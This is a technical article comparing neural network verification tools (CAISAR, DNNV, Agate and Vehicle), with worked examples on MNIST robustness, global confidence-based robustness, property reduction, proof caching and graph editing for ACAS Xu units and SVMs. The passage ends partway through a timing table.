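The CAISAR manual's robustness example, *(Local) Robustness of MNIST dataset*, uses 100 images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels (28 × 28) with brightness values from 0 to 1, and there are ten possible labels. The specification has 29 lines, excluding blank lines and the theory's opening and closing lines. Five import theories, two name types, 17 define predicates and five state the goal. A user who relies on the library's predicates writes less. The whole file for the two-row test, for example, has 16 lines.

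If CAISAR follows the pattern of that test, each image needs nine queries, one for each rival label. Each query has 3,136 bounds, four per pixel, and one comparison between outputs. The 100 images would therefore need 900 queries with about 2.8 million assertions in total, or about 97,000 for each line a person wrote.

Much of this is repetition. Before version 1.0, CAISAR had a special translation for robustness that worked out the tighter of the two ranges for each input. For PyRAT, it also put all the rival labels into one query, joined by "or". The general interpreter replaced it, at some cost in size:

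| Case | Method | Queries | Assertions per query | Total assertions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Test: 2 rows, 5 inputs, 5 labels | Special translation | 2 | 11 | 22 |
| Test: 2 rows, 5 inputs, 5 labels | General interpreter | 8 | 21 | 168 |
| 100 images, 784 pixels, 10 labels | Special translation | 100 | 1,569 | 156,900 |
| 100 images, 784 pixels, 10 labels | General interpreter | 900 | 3,137 | 2,823,300 |

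The image figures are calculated from the two layouts in the test. Later versions may produce fewer assertions, since the version 4.0 notes mention better handling of vectors. In return for the extra size, users can write their own predicates and have CAISAR translate them, whereas the special translation could handle only the properties its developers had written it for.

In the manual, nnenum's verdict on the 100 images is Invalid, meaning that at least one image fails, but CAISAR could not identify which one. The manual explains the verdict as a failure under a 1% perturbation, but the goal sets ε to 0.375, which allows each pixel to change by more than a third of the full range. A failure at 0.375 does not imply one at 0.01, because the larger ε allows images that the smaller one excludes. An earlier version of the example used 0.01, so the explanation probably dates from that version.

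The goal also differs from the definition of local robustness that the manual gives just before it. The definition requires the network to classify nearby images the same way as the original, whereas the goal requires it to choose the label in the CSV file. If the network classifies an image of a 4 and every nearby image as a 9, it is robust there by the definition but violates the goal. The unchanged image is itself a counterexample, so the goal is false however small ε is. A single misclassified image among the 100 would be enough to produce the verdict reported in the manual.

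### Global robustness

Local robustness applies only near chosen inputs, so proofs for 100 images establish nothing about the next one. Version 5.0 added global robustness, which covers a whole input domain, according to OCaml's release notes. The obvious way to define it is

for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x′) = f(x)

where f is again the network's decision. This is too strict to be useful. In the tiny network from the first section, A wins by 0.01 at (0.6, 0.23) and B wins by 0.01 at (0.6, 0.22). Every network with a boundary between two decisions has such pairs, and some are closer together than any ε one might choose.

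Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, deal with this by taking the network's confidence into account. In its simplest form, the property is

for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ ⇒ f(x′) = f(x)

Here conf(x) is the confidence of the network's decision at x, and κ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The usual measure of confidence is softmax, which divides the exponential of the highest score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Confidence is low near a decision boundary, so the property imposes no constraint there.

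With two labels, the confidence exceeds κ exactly when the winner's lead exceeds ln(κ/(1 − κ)), which is about 0.405 for κ = 0.6. In the tiny network, changing each input by at most 0.2 changes the lead by at most 0.4, whatever the starting point. A lead of more than 0.405 therefore stays positive, so the network is globally robust for ε = 0.2 and κ = 0.6. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the network is not locally robust at (0.6, 0.4) for the same distance, because A leads by only 0.35 there, and the resulting confidence of about 0.59 is too low for the global property to apply.

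A check of local robustness starts from a known x, so the prover searches only for x′. In the global version both are unknown, and a counterexample is a pair of inputs on which the network makes different decisions. Global robustness is therefore a 2-safety property, meaning one that a pair of runs can refute but a single run cannot. Athavale and colleagues check such properties by self-composition, analysing two copies of the network together as one larger network, and built their method on Marabou.

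Softmax is a further difficulty because exponentials are not linear. Athavale and colleagues replace it with an approximation that they prove sound. A cruder approximation uses the same principle. If the confidence exceeds κ, the winning label's score before softmax must exceed each rival's by more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)), however many labels there are. A prover can use these linear conditions in place of softmax. A proof then covers every input with confidence above κ, but because some other inputs also satisfy the conditions, a counterexample may have a confidence below κ.

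Alberti and colleagues named confidence-based properties as a next step for CAISAR shortly before version 5.0 came out. The constructs described above are enough to write one for the tiny network. This goal covers decisions for A:

```
goal global_robustness_A:
  let f = read_model "tiny.onnx" in
  forall x. has_length x 2 -> valid_input x ->
  forall z. has_length z 2 -> valid_input z ->
    bounded_by_epsilon (z - x) (0.2:t) ->
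    (f @@ x)[0] .- (f @@ x)[1] .>= (0.41:t) ->
    (f @@ z)[0] .>= (f @@ z)[1]
```

`valid_input` restricts each element to the range from 0 to 1, and `bounded_by_epsilon` limits each element of the difference between z and x. A lead of 0.41 corresponds to a confidence just above 0.6. A second goal with the labels swapped would cover decisions for B.

Analysing two runs of a network together is much harder than analysing one. The number of unknown inputs doubles, from 784 to 1,568 for an image of a digit. The number of ReLUs also doubles, which squares the number of possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs.

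If the threshold κ is too high, no input meets the condition and a Valid verdict is vacuous. On inputs between 0 and 1, the largest lead in the tiny network is 1.55, which gives a confidence of about 0.82, so this would happen with κ = 0.9. A user who keeps raising κ until the prover succeeds may end up with a vacuous proof. One safeguard is to find at least one realistic input whose confidence exceeds the threshold.

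### Limits and their consequences for a reviewer

CAISAR needs the length of every vector when it interprets a goal, because the lengths determine how many variables it creates. This works for a network with a fixed number of inputs, such as 5 or 784, but a user cannot state a property for vectors of every length and have CAISAR check it once.

Alternating quantifiers are a more serious limit. The grammar includes "exists", so a user can write the property about intruder positions and ownship speeds that VNN-LIB cannot express. The file passes the type checker, but CAISAR cannot turn the goal into a query. A user may be able to get round this by choosing a few candidate speeds and joining the conditions for each with "or". This new goal is stronger than the original property, so a Valid result proves the original, but after an Invalid result some other speed might still work.

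The most important limit for a reviewer is that the built-ins `read_model`, `@@`, `length` and `has_length` have names and types in WhyML but no definitions, as Alberti and colleagues acknowledge. CAISAR's interpreter, an OCaml program, determines their meaning. A reviewer can trace every predicate in the 29-line specification about handwritten digits down to these built-ins, but no further. There is also no formal definition against which to prove the interpreter correct. The Agda formalisation of VNN-LIB 2.0 gives an exact meaning to the queries such a translation produces, but doesn't cover the original WhyML.

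A definition and its translation into queries can diverge, as they did in CAISAR before version 1.0. The manual defined robustness on a dataset as "the decision for x′ equals the decision for x", explicitly ignoring the label in the data. But the queries in the test from that period compared the rival scores with the score of the label in the CSV file. If the network consistently misclassified an image, the written definition held, but the query had a counterexample. This mismatch could make a robust network fail but could not make a non-robust one pass. It would still have misled readers of the specification about what the prover had checked.

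The interpreter has since reduced this risk by unfolding the definition of robustness that the user reads. Users must still trust a small set of general operations, but every goal uses these operations and a reviewer can test them on small cases. To help with this, CAISAR can print the goal after interpretation (log option `InterpretGoal`) and the query that goes to the prover (`ProverSpec`). A reviewer cannot realistically read 2.8 million assertions, but can pick a row of the dataset, subtract and add ε by hand, and compare the results with the bounds in the query.

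The specification file alone may not be enough for such a check. It identifies networks and datasets by file name, so replacing one of those files changes the property without changing the specification's text. Users can also leave a constant such as ε without a value and supply it on the command line with `--define`. A reviewer therefore needs the exact command, ONNX files and CSV files as well as the WhyML text.

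## Two other designs: DNNV and Vehicle

DNNV and Vehicle also start from a single specification, but their developers had different priorities from CAISAR's. DNNV rewrites the network and the property into a form that a prover accepts, so it works with many provers while keeping its language fairly simple. Vehicle can call only one prover, but its users can also use the same specification to train a network and in a proof about the whole system that contains the network.

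### DNNV: specifications in Python

*DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) describes how hard it was to try a second prover before shared formats became common. The ACAS Xu properties were originally part of Reluplex's code, with a custom version of the prover for each property. Seven of the 13 provers in the study could read ONNX files, but each of those seven supported only 12 to 22 operators.

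DNNV takes an ONNX file, the name of a prover and a property written in DNNP, a language embedded in Python. Local robustness of the tiny network at (0.6, 0.4) looks like this:

```
from dnnv.properties import *
import numpy as np

N = Network("N")
x = np.array([[0.6, 0.4]])
e = Parameter("epsilon", type=float)

Forall(x_, Implies(
    (x - e) <= x_ <= (x + e),
    argmax(N(x_)) == argmax(N(x))))
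```

The user supplies the network's file and the value of epsilon on the command line. `x_` is an arbitrary input, and `x` is an ordinary Python array. The last line compares the network's decision at `x_` with its decision at `x`. CAISAR's example with handwritten digits uses a label from a dataset instead of the decision at `x`.

Because DNNP is embedded in Python, a specification can import any Python package. Shriver and colleagues' example imports a public dataset of clothing pictures and the same kind of loading code that a developer would use in training. It rescales each image by subtracting a mean of 0.2860 and dividing by a standard deviation of 0.3530. It also divides epsilon, the permitted change, by the standard deviation, so the user can state epsilon in ordinary units of pixel brightness.

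### Simplifying the network

DNNV's first step is to remove operators that provers do not support. Shriver and colleagues list seven such simplifications. The most useful is probably the one for batch normalisation, an operation that rescales the numbers between layers. If a layer computes Wx + b, and batch normalisation then subtracts μ, divides by σ, multiplies by γ and adds β, the result is

γ(Wx + b − μ)/σ + β = (γW/σ)x + (γ(b − μ)/σ + β)

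The right-hand side is again a weighted sum plus a constant, so a single layer with new weights can replace both operations. Marabou and Neurify, which lacked explicit support for batch normalisation, could then accept the network. Other simplifications merge two consecutive matrix multiplications, turn a multiplication followed by an addition into one Gemm, or delete operators that have no effect.

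Shriver and colleagues require the simplified network to give the same output as the original for every input. The equation above guarantees this for real numbers, but in floating point the two sides can round differently.

### Reducing a property to robustness

Some provers accept only one kind of property. MIPVerify, for example, requires local robustness. Shriver and colleagues show how DNNV adapts a different kind of property, using a clothing classifier as an example. If the network classifies a picture as a coat, the score for pullover must not be lower than the score for sneaker, because a coat looks more like a pullover than like a shoe.

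Suppose for simplicity that the network has only these three labels, with scores C, P and S. DNNV first negates the property. A violation is an input for which C is at least as high as P and S, and P is less than S. DNNV then writes each condition with "≤":

P − C ≤ 0  
S − C ≤ 0  
P − S ≤ −δ

Here δ is the smallest positive number that the computer's number format can represent. DNNV needs it because P < S is a strict inequality. It next adds two layers to the end of the network. The first has one ReLU for each condition:

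r₁ = max(0, P − C)  
r₂ = max(0, S − C)  
r₃ = max(0, P − S + δ)

The second returns two numbers, the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ and the constant 0. Each r is zero exactly when its condition holds, so the sum is zero exactly when the input violates the original property. That property therefore becomes "the first output is always greater than the second", which is a robustness property with two labels.

For scores C = 5, P = 1 and S = 3, all three ReLUs return zero, which correctly indicates a violation. With C = 5, P = 3 and S = 1, r₃ is just above 2 and the property holds. With C = 2, P = 1 and S = 3, the network's decision is sneaker, so the property does not apply. The sum is 1, which again counts as no violation.

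When the negated property contains an "or", DNNV builds a separate extended network for each alternative. Shriver and colleagues prove that the original property holds if and only if all the new properties hold. Their proof assumes that no number lies between −δ and 0, which is true of floating-point numbers but not of real numbers. A prover that reasons over real numbers could therefore miss a violation in that gap, but the gap is far too small to matter in most applications.

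### Coverage and maintenance

To measure the benefit, Shriver and colleagues collected 19 benchmarks from the literature and checked which of 13 provers could run on each. They excluded 24 of the 247 combinations because the prover could not handle the network's activation functions. Of the remaining 223, the provers supported 68 (30%) on their own and 166 (74%) through DNNV. With DNNV, Planet could run on 16 benchmarks instead of five, and nnenum on 13 instead of one. These figures count the benchmarks on which a prover can run, not the properties it can settle.

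A benchmark can also be impossible to translate. DNNV could not run a vehicle-collision benchmark because ONNX could not express the network's max-pooling operation on a flat list of numbers, although several provers could run the benchmark in its older format.

Adding a prover took relatively little code. About 2,000 of DNNV's 8,400 lines connect it to the 13 provers. The shortest connection is 89 lines, for BaB, which reuses Planet's translator, and the longest is 437, for Planet. But provers change quickly, so somebody has to keep these connections working, and it is unclear whether anyone still maintains DNNV. The 2021 list of provers includes neither α,β-CROWN nor PyRAT, which came first and third at VNN-COMP 2026, and Shriver entered that competition with a new tool, Agate.

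### Agate: one model for the whole problem

Agate extends DNNV's idea of adding the property to the network. According to the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, it turns an ONNX network and a specification, such as a VNN-LIB 2.0 query, into a single model that expresses whether a counterexample exists. The earlier tool DNNF uses a similar transformation but creates several subproblems, which Agate combines into one model. With sums like the one in the clothing example, the combined model could return the smallest sum, which is zero exactly when at least one alternative describes a violation.

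Agate then searches for a counterexample and, in parallel, tries to prove that none exists by propagating bounds and splitting the input range. It is currently a prover, not a platform for running other provers. In principle, any prover that can check whether one output reaches a given value could work on the combined model. Agate came last of the 13 tools in a competition that awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. This is weak evidence against the design, because a last-minute bug made Agate's counterexamples invalid.

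### Vehicle: a typed language

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) starts from a different problem. A proof about a network is usually a step towards showing that the car, aircraft or medical device containing it is safe. The paper's example is a car on a straight road, 6 units wide, in a changing cross-wind. A network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's sideways position and returns a change in sideways velocity. The wind speed can change by at most 1 per time step, and the sensor can be wrong by at most 0.25. The car must never leave the road.

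With different names, the network's part of the specification is:

```
@network
steer : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

plausible : Tensor Real [2] -> Bool
plausible s = -3.25 <= s ! 0 <= 3.25 and
              -3.25 <= s ! 1 <= 3.25

@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall s . plausible s =>
  -1.25 < steer s ! 0 + 2 * (s ! 0) - s ! 1 < 1.25
```

The operator `!` selects an element, so `s ! 0` is the current reading and `s ! 1` is the previous one. The readings can reach 3.25 because the road's edge is 3 units from the centre and the sensor adds an error of up to 0.25. The property requires the network's output to be within 1.25 of an ideal value, which is the previous reading minus twice the current one.

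The limit of 1.25 follows from the equations of motion. The ideal output cancels out the car's old position, its velocity and the existing wind, so the next position depends only on the new change in the wind (at most 1), the network's deviation from the ideal (less than 1.25) and the errors in the two readings (at most 0.25 each, with the current reading's error counted twice). These add up to less than 3, so the car stays on the road.

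Vehicle's types include tensor sizes, unlike CAISAR's. The compiler also reads the ONNX file and checks that the network's inputs and outputs match the declaration. If the declaration specifies two inputs and the network has five, the user gets an error before any prover runs.

### From a property to queries and back

Vehicle's compiler reduces a property to queries in much the same way as CAISAR's interpreter. The car's property gives two queries, one for an output that is too low and one for an output that is too high. In simplified notation, with x0 and x1 for the two readings and y0 for the output, the first is:

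```
x0 >= -3.25
x0 <= 3.25
x1 >= -3.25
x1 <= 3.25
y0 + 2 x0 - x1 <= -1.25
```

The second query has the same bounds and ends with `y0 + 2 x0 - x1 >= 1.25`. The last line of each query combines inputs and outputs. In 2022, provers based on abstract interpretation could not handle such conditions, which is one reason Daggitt and colleagues chose Marabou. Marabou proved both queries in about 20 seconds on a laptop, for a network with more than 20,000 nodes. Daggitt and colleagues admit that the network is far larger than the task needs.

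Vehicle can also convert units. *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (Daggitt, 2026) shows the queries for a version of the car example whose bounds are 0.09375 and 0.90625. These are the values of (s + 4)/8 at −3.25 and 3.25, which suggests that the network expects rescaled inputs. The last line of the first query becomes 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75. The property still uses positions on the road, so the user avoids calculating these numbers by hand, which VNN-LIB would require.

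When a property needs several queries, Vehicle records how to combine their answers in a file called the verification plan. For the car, the property is true if both queries are unsatisfiable. A plan can be more complicated when a property contains "exists". Suppose a user requires that, in the tiny network, label A wins everywhere in the square around (0.6, 0.4) and label B wins for at least one input between 0 and 1. The property is true if the first query is unsatisfiable and the second is satisfiable. Vehicle uses the plan to work out the result for the original property and translates any input found by the prover back into the variables of the specification.

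The *Verifying a specification* chapter of Vehicle's manual describes two main limits. Users cannot multiply one quantified variable by another or by itself, and they cannot alternate "for all" and "exists". CAISAR has the same difficulty with alternation, but Vehicle's compiler has an additional type check that shows users which part of the specification causes the problem.

### The proof cache

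Verification can take hours or days, so users may want to keep a result rather than run the prover again. Vehicle stores the result for each property in a folder called a verification cache (or proof cache), along with the queries, the plan and any counterexamples. An index file lists the location and hash of the specification, the networks and the datasets. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice it changes whenever the file changes.

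The command `vehicle validate` recalculates the hashes and compares them with those in the index. The check fails if someone has retrained the network, or merely moved or renamed a file. This detects an outdated proof quickly, but it does not test whether the proof was right. The cache stores the prover's answer, not a proof certificate that another program could check.

Another gap arises while the prover is running, because Vehicle loads the network from disk repeatedly and does not detect whether the file has changed between queries. Different queries could therefore refer to different networks. Users can avoid this by making the files read-only before they start.

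### Export to theorem provers

In an interactive theorem prover, a person builds a mathematical proof and the software checks every step. It can handle the physics of a car over an unlimited time, which the provers discussed so far cannot, but it works poorly with large networks. Earlier attempts to represent a network inside the theorem prover Coq (now called Rocq) had handled only networks of 10 or 20 nodes, according to the 2022 paper by Daggitt and colleagues.

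Vehicle divides the work between the two kinds of tool. Let N be the network, ψ(N) the property that it must satisfy and Φ(N) the safety of the whole system with that network. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, split the proof of Φ(N) into two parts:

ψ(N)  
for all f: ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(f)

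A network prover such as Marabou proves the first, and a person proves the second in the theorem prover, where the network is an unknown function f. For the car, the second proof is the argument above about wind and sensor errors, repeated for every time step.

The first version of Vehicle could export specifications only to Agda. The 2026 version also supports Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues proved the car's safety in all four. They also used Rocq and a model based on differential equations to prove that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely. They believe this is the first result of its kind in a general-purpose theorem prover.

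The link between the two parts is stronger in some theorem provers than in others. Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP* explains that Agda and Rocq call `vehicle validate` and accept the stored result if the hashes match. Isabelle has no such link, so the exported file assumes the property, and the user must make sure that it still matches the specification. Imandra has no link to the cache either. Even Agda can miss a change to the network during a session, because it repeats the check only when the exported file changes.

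This arrangement also requires more trust than a proof carried out entirely in Agda or Rocq. The theorem prover checks the argument about the car, but it accepts Marabou's answer and Vehicle's translation without checking them. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues acknowledge that the translation could change a property's meaning, but they consider the risk low because Vehicle's language is small.

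### Training with the same specification

A network trained only on data is unlikely to satisfy a demanding property, so Vehicle can also include the property in training. Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures its errors on the data. A true-or-false result doesn't work as a loss, because a small change to the network usually leaves the result the same. Vehicle's *Training with a specification* describes how the compiler turns each property into an additional loss for PyTorch or TensorFlow. For the requirement that A score at least as high as B, a suitable loss would be max(0, B − A), which is zero when the requirement holds and otherwise equals the amount by which B exceeds A.

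Such a translation must also give "and" and "or" a numerical meaning. In one scheme from Daggitt's talk, 0 means true and 1 means false. "Or" multiplies two values a and b, while "and" gives a + b − ab. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, "or" gives 0.1 and "and" gives 0.6. For "forall", the software cannot test every input, so it looks for inputs with a high loss. By default, it takes ten samples and moves each in the direction that increases the loss.

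A low loss therefore shows only that the search found no serious violation, and the network still needs a proof. According to Daggitt, how to treat quantifiers, and even what soundness should mean for such a translation, are open research questions. The practical advantage is that the developer trains and verifies the network against the same specification, so there are no separate versions of the requirement to keep consistent.

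### Which provers Vehicle can call

Marabou is still the only prover that Vehicle can run itself, according to the current manual and the manual for version 0.26.1. Early releases could also write queries only in Marabou's format. Vehicle can now write them in VNN-LIB as well, and Daggitt's talk gives VNN-LIB 2.0 as the target. Users can pass these files to another prover, but the manual describes no way to feed the answers back into the verification plan, so users would have to combine the answers by hand.

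Vehicle does not simplify networks for the prover either, or check whether the prover supports their operators. If Marabou rejects an operator, the user has to fix it. For someone who mainly wants to check a result with a different prover, DNNV's design is better than Vehicle's, but CAISAR is the more practical choice today. Vehicle is more useful to someone who needs a proof about a complete system. It is also under active development. Daggitt reports 22 contributors from seven universities, and applications that include a drone controller and a network intrusion detection system.

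### Types or Python?

In their 2022 paper, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues object that DNNP has no types and relies on Python's semantics. This would make it hard to export a DNNP property to a theorem prover, which needs an exact definition of every expression. They add that this dependence on Python makes DNNP difficult to use from other languages, such as C++.

The lack of types can also hide mistakes. If a user subtracts a list of 28 numbers from an image of 28 × 28 pixels, NumPy repeats the list for every row without warning. The resulting property is valid but may not be the one the user intended. In Vehicle, the list and the image have different types.

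Most developers of neural networks already know Python, and reusing the training code removes a common source of error, since a specification in another language may need its own copy of the rescaling formula, which can be wrong. But a DNNP property also depends on everything it imports. The clothing example downloads its dataset when it runs, so a reviewer would need the exact data and library versions as well as the specification. Python seems a reasonable choice for research and for comparing provers, while a typed language with its own definition is better suited to a specification that other people must review years later.

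The table compares the two designs with CAISAR and VNN-LIB 2.0. CAISAR can check several networks together only if the goal fits certain patterns, according to Girard-Satabin (2024), in *[release] Update changelog*. The provers listed for CAISAR include some added from the release notes on OCaml's package page.

| | CAISAR | DNNV | Vehicle | VNN-LIB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types | Yes, without vector lengths | None | Yes, with tensor sizes | Element type and shape of each tensor |
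| Several networks | Yes, in certain patterns | No | Yes in the language, but Marabou could not check them in 2022 | Yes |
| Datasets | CSV files | Any data that Python can load | Files named on the command line | None |
| Quantifiers | "For all" and "exists", not alternating | "For all" | "For all" and "exists", not alternating | One implicit "there exists" |
| Provers reached | PyRAT, Marabou, nnenum, α,β-CROWN, SAVer, SMT solvers | 13 in 2021 | Marabou directly, others through VNN-LIB files | Any prover that reads the format |
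| Output kept | Verdict; interpreted goal and query on request | Verdict, running times and a checked counterexample | Queries, plan, results, counterexamples and file hashes | None, as it is only a query format |

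## Rewriting the network so that an existing prover can check the property

Many provers accept only one network per query, with simple conditions on its inputs and outputs. A CAISAR specification can express more, such as passing one network's output to another or stating a distance in feet. CAISAR makes such a specification acceptable to a prover by building a new network that contains the original ones and part of the specification. Its developers call this graph editing. DNNV also adds nodes to networks, but to encode conditions on the outputs, whereas CAISAR mainly moves arithmetic into the network and leaves the comparisons in the query.

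### The Neural Intermediate Representation

CAISAR edits networks in an internal format, the Neural Intermediate Representation (NIR). Like ONNX, the NIR represents a network as a graph without cycles. Each node has an operation, links to the nodes that supply its inputs, and the shape and number type of its result. CAISAR's reference page for version 4.0, *Module Nir.Node*, lists 32 kinds of node, compared with the 193 operators in ONNX. Nodes that share a name with an ONNX operator follow operator set 13.

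CAISAR can read ONNX files, NNet files and support vector machines into this format, and write the graph out as an ONNX file or as formulas for general SMT solvers. It handles gradient-boosted trees, another kind of classifier, in a separate part of the program.

The NIR is simpler than ONNX in two ways that affect the editing. Each node returns a single value, and according to CAISAR's *Module Nir.Ngraph*, each graph has a single input shape. A property with three variables therefore needs a network that takes one vector of three numbers. In version 4.0, the NIR's nodes for convolution and max-pooling have names but no fields for inputs or weights, which suggests that CAISAR could not yet edit the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

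### Two networks become one

Alberti and colleagues explain the method with two networks. nn1 takes one number, nn2 takes two, and each returns one number. The property is that, for all x₀, x₁ and e within given bounds,

nn2(nn1(x₁), x₁ + e) + nn1(x₀) > 0

VNN-LIB 1.0 cannot express this because the property involves two networks, passes the output of one to the other, and performs an addition on an input. CAISAR replaces everything to the left of ">" with one new network, nn3, so the property becomes

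nn3(x₀, x₁, e) > 0

The translation works term by term. Bobot (2024), in *[nn_native] convert vector term to node with shape of arbitrary size*, a change to CAISAR's source code, uses these rules:

| In the specification | In the new graph |
|---|---|
| A variable, such as x₁ | Gather, which picks one element from the input vector |
| A number | Constant |
| `v[i]` | Gather |
| A vector made of separate elements | Concat |
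| a + b, a − b, a × b, a / b | Add, Sub, Mul, Div |
| −a | Mul by −1 |
| `f @@ v` | A copy of f's graph, with the node for v in place of its input |

The last rule also adjusts shapes. If f expects an image of 28 × 28 pixels and v is a list of 784 numbers, CAISAR inserts a Reshape node between them. At the same point, it reports an error if v does not have as many elements as f has inputs, a mistake that WhyML's type checker does not catch.

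To check the result on small numbers, suppose nn1(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and nn2(a, b) = max(0, b − a). The table shows how nn3 processes two inputs.

| Node in nn3 | Meaning | Input (0.8, 0.6, 0.1) | Input (0.3, 0.9, −0.2) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gather 0 | x₀ | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Gather 1 | x₁ | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Gather 2 | e | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Add | x₁ + e | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Copy of nn1 | nn1(x₁) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
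| Concat | The two inputs of nn2 | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.8, 0.7) |
| Copy of nn2 | nn2(nn1(x₁), x₁ + e) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Another copy of nn1 | nn1(x₀) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Add | The whole expression | 1.1 | 0 |

The original formula gives the same totals. For the first input, the total is max(0, 0.7 − 0.2) + 0.6 = 1.1, so the property holds. For the second, the total is 0 + 0, which is not greater than 0, so (0.3, 0.9, −0.2) is a counterexample to both versions of the property.

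The same argument applies to any expression that follows the rules. Variables and constants start with the right values. If the inputs of an Add node have the right values, so does its result. The same holds for the other nodes, up to the final output. Alberti and colleagues state that the new formula should be equivalent to the old one, but unlike Shriver and colleagues with DNNV, they do not publish a proof. The argument also assumes that CAISAR reads and writes the ONNX files correctly and the arithmetic is exact. In practice, CAISAR writes specifications with 64-bit numbers, while the ACAS Xu networks compute with 32-bit ones.

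nn3 contains two copies of nn1 because the property applies it to two different inputs. If a goal uses exactly the same term twice, CAISAR needs only one copy, because Bobot's code remembers the terms it has already converted. A robustness goal that mentions `(f @@ x)[0]` and `(f @@ x)[1]`, for instance, gives one copy of f with two Gather nodes after it.

CAISAR uses the same method to compare two networks, such as an original and its quantised version. It combines them into one network that passes the same input to both and subtracts one output from the other, so the prover only has to check that the difference stays within a limit.

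### Physical units inside the network

Graph editing also lets users write requirements in physical units. ACAS Xu property 1 concerns an intruder at least 55,947.691 feet away, but the networks never receive a distance in feet. Their developers normalised each input before training:

normalised value = (physical value − mean) / range

The networks' outputs are on a different scale as well. These are the limits in property 1 before and after normalisation:

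| Quantity | Physical limit | Mean | Range | Network's limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Distance to the intruder | at least 55,947.691 | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | at least 0.6 |
| Ownship's speed | at least 1,145 | 650 | 1,100 | at least 0.45 |
| Intruder's speed | at most 60 | 600 | 1,200 | at most −0.45 |
| Score for clear of conflict | at most 1,500 | 7.5189 | 373.9499 | at most 3.9911 |

The last column matches the numbers in CAISAR's tutorial, which uses the normalised form. A pilot or aviation engineer could judge whether 1,145 feet per second is a sensible limit, but could do little with 0.45. Alberti and colleagues call this difference between the expert's terms and the network's numbers the embedding gap.

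Since version 2.0, CAISAR's ACAS Xu example has contained the conversion itself. The user writes a contract with the physical limits, and the body of the function normalises the input, runs the network and converts the score back:

```
let j = normalize_input x in
let o = (f @@ j)[0] in
denormalize_output o
```

CAISAR turns these lines into nodes by the same rules as before. For each of the five inputs, a Gather selects the number, a Sub subtracts the mean and a Div divides by the range. A Concat joins the results into the original network's input vector. After the network, a Gather selects the clear-of-conflict score, a Mul multiplies it by 373.9499, and an Add adds 7.5189. The query can then use 55,947.691, 1,145, 60 and 1,500 directly.

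This adds nearly 20 nodes to do something that needs none. Because normalisation is linear, one could include it in the weights of the network's first layer, much as DNNV merges batch normalisation into the layer before it. If the first layer multiplies the normalised distance by w, the product is

w(x − 19,791.091)/60,261 = (w/60,261)x − 19,791.091w/60,261

so the new weight is w/60,261, and the last term joins the layer's constant. Vehicle avoids changing the network at all by putting the conversion into the query's conditions. CAISAR's method is more general, since the calculation before one network can include another network, but it makes simple cases slower than necessary. On several ACAS Xu properties that PyRAT had proved with normalised inputs, it ran out of time on the edited network.

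The conversion also has to be right. The type checker would not catch the mistake if a user swapped the means and ranges of the two speeds. An intruder's speed of 60 would then become (60 − 650)/1,100, or about −0.54, and a speed of 0 would become about −0.59. The prover would check the range from −0.59 to −0.54 instead of the correct range, −0.5 to −0.45. These ranges do not overlap, so a Valid verdict would cover none of the situations in the requirement.

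Even if the specification converts inputs correctly, the aircraft may not, because the deployed system normalises its sensor readings with separate code that CAISAR does not check. Users still have to confirm that both use the same constants and precision. For example, a 32-bit floating-point number near 55,947 can only be a multiple of 1/256, so it cannot store 55,947.691 exactly. The error is less than a thousandth of a foot, which is too small to matter to a pilot but could affect a proof if the property holds by a very small margin.

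### Support vector machines as graphs

A support vector machine (SVM) classifies an input by comparing it with selected examples from its training data, the support vectors. To choose between labels A and B, it calculates

(sum of cⱼ k(x, Sⱼ) over A's support vectors) − (sum of cⱼ k(x, Sⱼ) over B's support vectors) + i

Each S is a support vector, each c is a coefficient from training and i is a constant. The kernel k measures how similar the input is to a support vector. A linear kernel multiplies the two vectors element by element and adds the products. The machine chooses A if the formula's result is positive and B if it is negative.

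Suppose A has one support vector, (1, 0), B has one, (0, 1), both coefficients are 1, and i is 0.1. For the input (0.6, 0.4), the result is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the machine classifies the input as A.

With more than two labels, many SVMs compare every pair of labels and count the wins. Ten digits make 45 pairs, and each digit can win between zero and nine comparisons. Labels can tie. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one win.

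CAISAR represents an SVM as a graph that calculates the kernel for every support vector, makes the pairwise comparisons, checks whether each result is positive, and adds up the wins. The kernel can be linear, polynomial, or a radial basis function, which depends on the distance between the input and a support vector. The radial kernel arrived in version 5.0, according to OCaml's release notes. Once the SVM is in this form, CAISAR can edit it or send it to a prover like any other network.

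Ties are more common here than in a neural network because the SVM's scores are whole numbers between zero and nine rather than real numbers. CAISAR counts ties as violations for some provers, so an SVM is more likely to get a false Invalid verdict. Alberti and colleagues also treat the probability of a pairwise result of exactly zero as negligible. This is reasonable for random inputs, but a proof has to cover every input, including those on the boundary between two labels.

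Alberti and colleagues tested the conversion on a linear-kernel SVM from SAVer's developers that classifies handwritten digits. They checked its local robustness for ten images from the standard MNIST dataset, using both SAVer, which analyses SVMs directly, and PyRAT, which received CAISAR's graph.

| Image | Verdict of both provers | SAVer (ms) | PyRAT through CAISAR (ms) | Ratio |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
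| 0 | Valid | 35 | 19,101 | 546 |
| 1 | Invalid | 49 | 20,740 | 423 |
| 2 | Valid | 53 | 18,552 | 350 |
| 3 | Valid | 41 | 22,001 | 537 |
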